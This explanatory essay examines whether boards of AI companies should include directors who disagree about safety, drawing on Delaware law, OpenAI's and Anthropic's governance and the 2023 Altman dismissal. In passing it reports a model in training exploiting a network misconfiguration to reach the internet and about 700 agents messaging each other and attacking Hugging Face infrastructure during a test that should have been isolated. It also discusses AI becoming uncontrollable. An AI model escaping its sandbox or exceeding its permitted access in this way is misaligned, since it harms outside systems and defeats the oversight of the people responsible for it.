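# Should AI company boards include directors who disagree about safety, and how could they debate well?

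## What does the board of an AI company decide, and what is a director's safety outlook?

A board of directors is the small group of people with final authority over a company. Shareholders supply the money and managers do the daily work, while the board chooses the top managers, approves their main plans and is legally responsible for overseeing them. Most boards weigh risks that fall largely on the company itself. Boards of companies that build the most capable AI systems must also consider risks to outsiders, because the companies' own leaders say their products could harm people who never chose to use them. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) noted that the company had warned its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people.

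Experts disagree about how seriously to take such warnings. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita has since proposed that AI companies deliberately seat directors with a wider range of views than ordinary boards have.

### What a board does

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the business of a corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a large company, other people manage the business under the board's direction. Directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. They also oversee the company's risks and approve strategy, budgets and the largest contracts, which can involve very large sums. In *Anthropic Files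 Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

According to the legal teaching text on Open Casebook, shareholders have no right to run the business themselves. They act mainly by electing and removing directors. The same limit applies to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the company's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) reports that the trustees can replace those directors, but that the filing gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

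Unless a company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can carry a vote, so a lone dissenter cannot block a decision by voting against it. Under the statute, however, a board may act without a meeting only if every director consents, in writing or electronically. A dissenter who withholds consent therefore forces the board to meet before it acts, and the objection can at least be heard there.

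Boards do much of their detailed work in committees of a few directors. For example, an audit committee checks the accounts and a nominating committee proposes new directors. A committee can use nearly all the full board's powers for its assigned task, but it cannot change the company's bylaws or approve matters that legally require a shareholder vote. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

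### The AI decisions that can reach directors

The clearest case is the release of a model. Since October 2025 OpenAI has had two boards, one for a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and one for the for-profit company that it controls and whose directors it appoints. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which Fortune (2025) described as a four-person panel that can halt the release of AI systems it finds unsafe. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to settle the state's review of its restructuring, lets the committee halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. These thresholds are levels of dangerous capability at which the company's written policy requires stronger safeguards. How much stricter than the policy the committee is therefore depends on its members' judgment.

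They have formally requested a delay twice, according to testimony by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, also quotes him as saying that on many other occasions the committee asked for more data before its final review, and that the request itself held up the model. Directors can therefore slow a release without voting to delay it. The public record does not show when these delays occurred or what prompted them.

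A pause in training is less clearly a board decision, because managers may have to act within minutes. On September 20, 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account of the episode, adds that OpenAI has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A board cannot meet that quickly, so directors are better suited to slower decisions, such as what evidence managers must produce before training resumes and how much delay to the next model the company will accept.

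Directors may also have to consider changes to the company's safety policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2025). These policies set in advance which tests a model must undergo and which safeguards must follow, so one change can affect many later releases. The memorandum gives OpenAI's committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions relating to safety and security. That seems to include changes to the Preparedness Framework, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published how it interprets the phrase.

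All of these powers depend on what directors know, and most directors serve part-time alongside a main job elsewhere. The Decoder reported in 2024, when OpenAI's committee took its present form, that senior managers brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. This reliance is reasonable because nobody could personally check everything at a large company, but it means that managers largely decide which problems a board hears about.

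An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. About 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that should have been isolated. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages in May. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and by July 7 the company had patched it and resumed testing. Each of these steps involved a decision about safety, and the group could not establish whether anyone told the committee about any of them. It also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI may brief its directors better than outsiders can see. But a committee's power to halt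 a release is of little use if nobody tells it about the reasons to do so.

### Whom a director serves

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to use their power for the benefit of others. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* names two, care and loyalty. Care requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding, and loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Directors owe these duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, so a director nominated by an investor may not simply take that investor's side. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally decline to second-guess directors who have acted with care and without a conflict of interest.

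An independent director is a board member who is not an executive of the company and has no other material tie to it. The California memorandum requires a majority of such directors on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company but lets that board determine who qualifies, which can be contentious. Not For Private Gain notes that two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are notable OpenAI customers, and suggests that this may create a conflict. Independence concerns only a director's ties, so an independent director of an AI company may think its products harmless or very dangerous.

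A board observer may attend meetings and read the board's papers but has no vote. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and observes the company's board without being a member. He may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Unusually for an observer, he chairs the committee that can stop the company's products, although he cannot vote on its budget.

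Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have somewhat different duties from those of an ordinary corporation. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

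The statute doesn't say how directors should strike the balance. They satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A Delaware court first applied this test in July 2026, in a dispute over the financing of a private company, and dismissed the shareholders' claims. According to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the court took the last phrase to rule out only corporate waste. They are lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, which also acts for Anthropic in its share sale, but their account of the test follows the statute closely. On that reading, two directors of the same company could vote opposite ways on releasing a model and both do their duty.

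Only shareholders can sue over the balance that directors strike, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's report expected for Anthropic, listing would lower the threshold from $30 billion of stock to $2 million. People harmed by a model have no claim under these provisions. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) reports that legal scholars doubt for this reason whether the public benefit corporation can hold directors to account.

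OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general goes further on safety and security, where the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. This rule narrows what directors can argue about, but they can still disagree about how to serve the mission. One may think humanity gains most from a cautious release, while another thinks every month of delay keeps useful medicine from the sick.

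### What a safety outlook is

The law settles what directors must consider but leaves them to decide how much weight each consideration gets. On AI risk, that weighting depends on a director's safety outlook, meaning their view of how likely serious harm from AI is, how near it is, and how much delay or cost is justified to avoid it. These views can vary separately. A director may think a catastrophe quite probable but decades away, and see no reason to hold back this year's model, while another may think it improbable and still accept months of lost revenue to guard against it. Mowshowitz also separates the danger from the costs of avoiding it when he criticises Anthropic's filing, which he thinks plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

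"Harm" is a broad term here. Kolter has said his committee's remit extends well beyond existential concerns, and Fortune's examples ranged from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage their users' mental health. Someone may worry a lot about one of these and very little about the other.

Suppose a board must decide whether to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Waiting three months for stronger safeguards would cost $400 million in sales. Two directors, Lind and Marsh, both hold doctorates in machine learning and have read the same test results. Lind thinks there is a 2 percent chance that immediate release leads to a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, and that waiting would halve that chance. Waiting would therefore avoid an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is more than the lost sales, so she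 votes to wait. Marsh agrees about the safeguards and the size of the damage, but he puts the chance at 0.2 percent because he believes attackers already have tools nearly as good. By his estimate, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only $100 million, so he votes to release.

More technical knowledge would not obviously lead the two directors to agree, because the tests measured what the model can do and they disagree about how other people will use it.

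The other elements of a director's outlook can change a vote just as easily. If Marsh believed that a company should pay up to ten times the expected loss to avoid irreversible damage to strangers, he would accept a delay costing up to $1 billion and vote to wait, even with his risk estimate still at 0.2 percent. If Lind came to think that her 2 percent applied only to models two years off, delaying this one would do little to reduce the risk, and she might prefer to spend the $400 million on safeguards for its successors. Real directors seldom have figures like these, and would be right to distrust them if they did. The arithmetic only makes explicit a disagreement that would otherwise show up as one director sounding nervous and another sounding relaxed.

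Suppose Reyes, a retired hospital finance chief who has never trained a model, replaces Marsh. She has seen ransomware, software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays, shut down a hospital, and she arrives at the same estimates as Lind and the same view of what safety is worth. The board now has a more diverse set of skills, but its directors no longer disagree about safety.

Differences in safety outlook are also distinct from demographic differences in age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, none of which mattered in the example. Having a safety outlook also differs from representing an interest group. A company might reserve a seat for someone who speaks for its employees or customers, but employees of AI companies disagree among themselves about risk, and that director would owe the same fiduciary duties as every other. Some of these differences may go together in practice,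 if people from certain careers tend to worry more than others. But a nominating committee cannot infer a candidate's outlook from a CV, so it has to ask. The answer may change, because directors can revise their estimates when a colleague shows them something they had missed.

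## Who has proposed boards with differing views on AI risk, and on what grounds?

About two weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI, Tallarita (2023) drew "five lessons — and one dire warning" from the affair in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Business Review article about AI and other socially sensitive technologies. He discusses boards with differing views only in the fifth lesson. In the first four, he explains why the choice of directors mattered to him and why he had limited expectations of it.

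### Four lessons about profit

According to a summary in Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, the first lesson is that a company serious about a social purpose cannot rely on ordinary corporate governance and has to limit the power of its investors and executives. OpenAI had tried to do this by putting the business that took investors' money under the full control of a nonprofit.

The second lesson is that the profit motive is hard to contain, even with inventive structures. To describe this, Tallarita borrowed the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the pull that moves a company from its social aims towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* credits him with being the first to apply it to AI companies.

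Hart and Zingales had listed companies in mind. In their example, a bidder offers to buy the shares of a "clean" company at a premium and plans to raise its profits by making it "dirty". Shareholders who dislike the harm may still sell, because each holds too few shares to feel responsible for the outcome. Suppose a shareholder would gain $10 by selling and would give up $1,000 to prevent the damage. She would refuse if her decision alone settled the matter, but if she thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that it does, refusing is worth only ten cents to her, so she sells. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep control. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so a company can become dirty even without a bidder.

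The law professor Matteo Gatti reviewed Tallarita's article in June 2024 for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work. He reports Tallarita's observation that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had no formal say in the company but could hire Altman and his key staff directly. That would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, and restrictions on a company do not bind employees who leave. Tallarita also doubted that anyone involved had wanted an airtight ban on pursuing profit, since the investors had put in large sums. He thought a company with such a ban would raise less money than a rival that left the matter vague.

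The third lesson is that independence from executives and investors removes one reason for directors to neglect the social goal but doesn't give them a reason to pursue it. Tallarita suggested incentives designed around social aims and outside scrutiny of the board's decisions. His fourth lesson is that companies should try to make safety profitable. He wrote that the best hope for private governance of AI safety "is to strike an alliance with the profit motive", though he doubted whether such governance is achievable at all.

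### Cognitive distance

The fifth lesson is that AI companies should make board composition a top priority. They "should strive for greater cognitive distance than more conventional companies", as quoted in Board Agenda, and their boardroom norms should strongly reward directors who commit time and discuss with an open mind.

Cognitive distance means how far apart people are in what they know and how they interpret it. The Dutch economist Bart Nooteboom and colleagues used the phrase in research on firms that learn from each other. A partner who knows exactly what you know has nothing to teach you, while one whose knowledge is completely foreign may have a lot to teach but you will not understand it. The value of working together should therefore rise with distance at first and later fall. Tallarita plausibly borrowed the phrase from this research, but this is unconfirmed, as neither Jotwell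 nor Board Agenda connects the two uses.

In a toy model, the distance D between two people runs from 0, where they know the same things and interpret them the same way, to 1, where neither can understand the other at all. The novelty of what they can tell each other equals D, and the share that each understands equals 1 − D, so the value of their conversation is the product, D × (1 − D). The value is 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 again at 0.9. It peaks at D = 0.5, where the slope, 1 − 2D, is zero.

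The best distance grows if people get better at understanding each other. Suppose long acquaintance raises the share they understand to 1 − 0.625D. The best distance is now 0.8, with a value of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the first calculation, a distance of 0.8 had a value of only 0.16, less than the 0.25 possible at a shorter distance. If something like this holds for boards, the two parts of Tallarita's advice depend on each other. A company that seated very different directors and gave them four short meetings a year could do worse than one with a more uniform board.

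The formula is only an illustration, and someone would have to measure whether there is a peak for boards and, if so, where it lies. Firms in an alliance can each use what they learn in their own way, whereas a board has to reach a single decision. Very different boards can also have the same average distance. A board of nine contains 36 pairs of directors. If eight directors think alike and the ninth stands 0.9 away from each of them, the average distance is 0.2. If the board instead splits into camps of four and five that stand 0.36 apart, the average is the same. There is no reason to expect a board with a lone dissenter to argue in the same way as one with two camps of nearly equal size.

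Cognitive distance also doesn't quite capture disagreement about safety. Two directors could interpret every test result the same way and still disagree, because one would accept more delay to avoid the same harm. A board chosen only for its range of knowledge might end up agreeing about risk, like the board in the earlier example after the hospital finance chief joined.

According to Board Agenda, Tallarita apparently thought that the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman may have had too little cognitive distance because it contained many AI experts, and that its successor, with more mainstream business people, may have had too little as well. This is a journalist's paraphrase and deserves some caution, and Jotwell's longer review leaves the claim out. Board Agenda also explains cognitive distance as the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks, and by that definition a board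 of business people should be far from the developers. The two diagnoses are consistent only if the relevant distance is among the directors themselves. Even then, the first is debatable, since the supposedly like-minded experts disagreed badly enough to dismiss their chief executive.

### What a mixed board could not fix

Tallarita warned that no board, however well chosen, can be a long-term substitute for public control of catastrophic risk. According to Jotwell, he reasoned from the theory of incomplete contracts. No contract can foresee everything, so the parties agree on who will decide when something unforeseen happens. Economists call this power to decide a residual right of control, and in a company the board largely holds it. Tallarita regarded this right as the main safety valve in corporate governance, and he asked what use it would be if an AI system became uncontrollable. The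 board might then have the right to shut the system down but be unable to do so.

Tallarita therefore called for "extraordinary legal controls" of the kind that governments apply to nuclear proliferation and biohazards, with corporate governance helping only "in the transitional phase". On the same theory, board composition matters during that phase because people can still stop these systems, as OpenAI did when it halted training in September 2026, so a lot depends on the judgment of whoever holds the right to decide. Tallarita gave no date for the end of the transition, and it is hard to see how a board would recognise it.

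Gatti found Tallarita's article "informative and timely" and accepted that more varied boards would be an improvement, but he noted that it gave no overall roadmap for combining profit with safety. He explained why leaving matters to a board's discretion works reasonably well for investors but may not work for anyone else. Managers' interests often match those of investors because financial markets, the job market and the threat of takeover push managers to serve investors, and share-based pay rewards a rising share price. Nothing comparable rewards managers for avoiding harm to outsiders. Attempts to tie pay to social goals have struggled, as Tallarita has argued elsewhere with Lucian Bebchuk.

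If that is correct, directors with varied views on safety would be supervising managers whose incentives mostly push them in one direction. Gatti concluded that unless those incentives can be changed, companies would need more specific contracts that include social duties. The options he listed included directors appointed by stakeholders, perhaps with veto power, a right for some of those affected to sue on the company's behalf, and wider fiduciary duties. He was unsure who would argue for the public when lawyers draft such terms, since the lawyers owe loyalty to the managers or investors who pay them.

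*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the difficulty to pressure from outside the boardroom. Hart and Zingales suggested remedies that take power from ordinary shareholders, such as special charter provisions, shares with unequal votes and boards entrenched like those of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same logic, but they also paid essential employees and suppliers partly in equity. This created what the chapter calls superstakeholders, people and firms with a large stake in future profits who can also cripple the company by leaving. At OpenAI they were Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, and the staff, whose equity was priced on a company valuation of $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion early in 2024. The chapter acknowledges that its account of November 2023 is speculative, but the account explains how a board that owed nothing to shareholders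 could still have to give way.

More disagreement among the directors would not have changed who could leave. Different knowledge on the board might have helped a little. The chapter suggests that the nonprofit's board was too far from daily operations to sense how staff and Microsoft would react, and a director who knew the workforce well might have warned the others. Anthropic's plan to list its shares would also give it dispersed shareholders, as in Hart and Zingales's original example, though the trustees' right to elect most of its directors should make a hostile takeover harder.

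The chapter looks mainly to pay and finance for a solution. Companies could give employees more shares after, say, three years if they had met safety goals and fewer if accidents had occurred. But whoever measures safety would in effect set everyone's pay, so the chapter favors an outside referee resembling Anthropic's trust over a board that might itself have drifted. Also, a researcher whose shares vest in three years has little reason to worry about a danger decades away. Companies could instead pay staff in cash raised by selling unusual kinds of debt, including bonds that they need not repay if they meet social goals. But few investors buy such debt, and the chapter's conclusion is close to Tallarita's view that citizens who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

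### Rival ideas about who should sit

Other writers agree that AI companies need new voices but disagree about whose. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a legally required committee of safety experts. The sociologist Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, would give power to employees. The technology entrepreneur Chavez (2023), in *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, suggested academic and professional disciplines from which to choose directors. Some months before the OpenAI crisis, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, examined an ethics board separate from the board of directors.

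| Proposal | Who would sit | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Nguyen | Three independent directors, all AI safety experts | Review safety practices and audits, and make recommendations to the full board |
| Ferreras | Representatives whom the company's workers elect, in a second chamber | Veto the main strategic decisions and help to choose top managers |
| Chavez | One director from each of five disciplines | Vote as ordinary directors |
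| Schuett and colleagues | Technical, ethical and legal experts from varied backgrounds | Advise the company or, under a contract, bind it |

Fan and Nguyen started from the departures of safety staff at OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left in 2020 over safety concerns and founded Anthropic with other former colleagues, and in May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, created the year before, resigned. Fan and Nguyen took these departures as a sign that putting a nonprofit above a for-profit company did not protect safety. They also reviewed federal policy and the lawsuits against AI companies, most of them about copyright, and found that none of it addressed the problem. They propose amending state corporate law to provide for an AI safety committee, modeled on the audit, compensation and nominating committees that public companies already have. The committee would draw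 up a framework of safety rules, order periodic audits and set up a system for holding managers to account. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money they would rather spend on building models.

Such a committee would bring expertise, but not necessarily disagreement. By Fan and Nguyen's account, an audit committee needs a financial expert, while everyone on the safety committee would be a specialist. Three researchers from one small field may know much the same things. They might still differ about how dangerous AI is, but the proposal doesn't require it. Fan and Nguyen are wary of boards whose members share an ideology, such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. They suggest that the trade association of American venture capitalists could publish a list of candidates, which would give an investors'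 group some influence over who appears on it.

The committee would also have modest power, because it would only make recommendations and its three members could be outvoted six to three on a board of nine. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is stronger because it can halt a release. OpenAI has also added expertise without any law requiring it. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed to its board Paul Christiano, who led the company's alignment research (on making AI systems act in line with human interests) from 2017 to 2021.

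Ferreras thinks the relevant experts already work for the companies. AI changes constantly, so regulators learn about each development later than the people building it, and tend either to stifle useful work or to let the industry write its own rules. Employees, who know the most, have the least say. She cites an open letter in which AI workers complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. She does not expect whistleblower protection to solve this, because companies can offer departing staff generous packages in return for silence.

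She therefore proposes a second chamber, elected by workers, alongside the board that represents investors. The two chambers would jointly choose the top managers, and either could block a major strategic decision. She compares a company run only by its shareholders to a Britain with a House of Lords but no House of Commons. Her proposal goes further than the German system, in which workers elect half of the supervisory board in large companies but the investors' side picks the chair, who can break ties.

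A worker chamber at OpenAI in November 2023 would probably have vetoed Altman's dismissal, which is awkward for Ferreras. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed the letter demanding his return, and the signatories rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Ferreras could reply that these employees were also investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the related point that staff who receive only a salary tend to prefer stable, less risky choices, because they lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Whether a workers' veto would favour caution may therefore depend on how the company pays its workers. If most of them hold valuable shares, the worker chamber could add to the pressure for profit.

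Writing in The Information, a technology news site, Chavez recommended a neuroscientist, a political strategist, a data ethicist, a philosopher of mind and an interdisciplinary computer scientist as directors. The philosopher and the neuroscientist would make sense for a company that aims to build a machine that thinks as people do. Chavez also concluded from the crisis that chaos follows when a board is not aligned with the objectives of management and investors, though he also wanted checks that balance safety against commercial interests. His directors would differ more clearly in training than in their views on safety. If the company required directors to agree with management's aims, it could fill all five seats without admitting anyone who might vote to hold back a model.

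Schuett and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by leaving the board of directors as it is and considering a separate ethics board, which they define as a group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Among other things, it could review releases and receive complaints from whistleblowers. They value diversity chiefly because people with different backgrounds are more likely to notice a danger that nobody has met before. They recommend that companies consider gender, race and geography as well as expertise, and represent historically marginalised communities, because AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most. An ethics board can be larger than a board of directors because it does not run the company, and most of those they examined had between 10 and 20 members.

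They also discuss the time members give, which Tallarita wanted boards to reward. Members could work full-time, part-time for 15 to 20 hours a week, or for an hour or two when needed. More hours would let them study difficult cases properly, but the relevant experts are scarce and usually have other jobs. Axon, which makes tasers and police technology, held two official ethics board meetings a year and paid each member $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting, so a member who attended both earned $15,000. Members of the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions for Facebook's owner, Meta, work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries.

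They describe two failures that anyone who wants a board with differing views can learn from. Google announced an external advisory council that included two controversial members. Staff petitioned for their removal, and the company closed the council within a week. The members of Axon's AI ethics board agreed with each other more than with the company. In 2022 Axon announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them, and nine of the eleven resigned.

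An ethics board's influence depends largely on whether the company must follow its decisions. A board of employees gets information easily, but senior managers can disband it. A contract can bind the company to an external board's decisions, although the company could still ignore one and accept liability for the breach. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in April 2023, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and these concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram.

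## Did differing views on safety bring down the OpenAI board of 2023?

Differing views on safety probably did not bring down the board by themselves. The directors who dismissed Altman said they could no longer rely on what he told them, and other people who had worked closely with him have since said much the same under oath. Altman returned because the staff and Microsoft could have left and taken most of the company's value with them. Safety mattered indirectly, because a director who thinks a technology is dangerous has more to fear from inaccurate reports about it.

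Much of the sworn evidence comes from the lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and at the trial in spring 2026 his lawyers used the testimony of former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility. The witnesses may still be right, but Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers had no reason to bring out evidence in Altman's favor.

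### Six directors where there had been nine

At the start of 2023 nine people sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March because he was investing in other AI companies. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left at about the same time. Musk was about to start a rival to OpenAI, and Zilis is the mother of four of his children, as AI Law Wiki's *News Musk v Altman Trial Day 6 2026* (2026) notes in its summary of her testimony. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in the summer to run for president. That left six directors.

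| Director | Position in November 2023 | Public position on AI risk | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Took the risk of catastrophe seriously and favoured gradual releases so that society could adapt | Lost his post and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Supported the company's policy of gradual release | Absent from the call, lost the chair |
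| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and co-founder | Thought AI far beyond human ability might arrive within the decade, and co-led research on controlling it | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Few detailed statements | Voted for it |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University | Wanted companies to back their safety promises with costly action | Voted for it |
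| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Few detailed statements, but ties to effective altruism | Voted for it |

People on both sides of the vote worried about AI. In May 2023 Altman and Sutskever both signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They may have differed about how much delay that risk justified.

The directors could not agree on how to fill the three empty seats. In her 2025 biography of Altman, Keach Hagey describes independent directors who wanted an AI safety specialist and came to suspect Altman and Brockman of stalling. Each side had reason to fear the other's candidates, since one or two new directors could decide who controlled the board.

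The vacancies also reduced the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman. On a board of six, dismissal took four votes, so all four directors who wanted him out had to vote for it. On the earlier board of nine, they would have needed a fifth vote. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony that he had weighed his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. In a 2025 deposition, he explained that he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. By his account, the departures may have determined when the dismissal happened, even if they had nothing to do with the reasons for it.

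### The complaints and the paper

The independent directors' complaints went back at least to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner later said the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest. Her most serious charge was that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

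Some of this has innocent explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview of technology it had largely built already, and few people there expected it to become famous within a week. The company has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement and that he made no money from it. But if directors first hear of a launch from the public, they cannot ask questions beforehand, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

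In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It relied on the idea of a costly signal, a step that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean what they promised. For example, a company that gives up several months of sales to finish its safety tests is more believable than one that only promises to be careful. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had led competitors to rush, unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude.

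The New York Times reported soon after Altman's dismissal that he had complained about Toner's paper to her and to colleagues, saying that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. According to Hetzner, she said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, and that they were already seriously discussing his removal by then. So the paper did not start the plan to dismiss him, though the dispute over it probably confirmed the directors' distrust.

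In this affair, the board came closest to an open disagreement about safety when a director publicly criticised the company's safety record. This led to an argument about whether she should have published the criticism, and then about whether Altman had told other directors the truth. There is little sign that the full board discussed whether she was right about ChatGPT.

Meanwhile, two senior executives were bringing complaints to the independent directors. Sutskever sent them a memo of about 50 pages accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had believed what she gave him without checking it with others involved, and that in hindsight he had known some of it only secondhand.

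### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, 2023, Altman joined a noon video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. This account comes from a post by Brockman, reported in Fortune (2023). Brockman lost his role as chair the same day and then resigned from the company. Murati became interim chief executive. The board's announcement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", which had made it harder for the board to do its job.

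The board said Sam Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written within days, reported that official explanations had multiplied without making the reason any clearer. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal served the nonprofit's mission, which many listeners took to mean safety. An executive wrote to employees that the removal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with safety practices.

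The directors had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. That left them without allies when the news broke. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In text messages that jurors later saw, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

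Murati was soon trying to bring him back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and employees signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board resigned. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Bloomberg, counts more than 700 signatures from about 770 staff, slightly more than Fan and Nguyen's figure. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) retells the episode from the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired, and said he regretted his part in the firing.

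Late on Tuesday the parties settled. Altman returned as chief executive but did not at first rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors from business and government joined him. California Insider reports that at the trial, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Altman confirmed that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successor.

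### The review that nobody outside has read

The departing directors had insisted on an outside investigation as part of the settlement, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the board for moving fast, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer the accusations.

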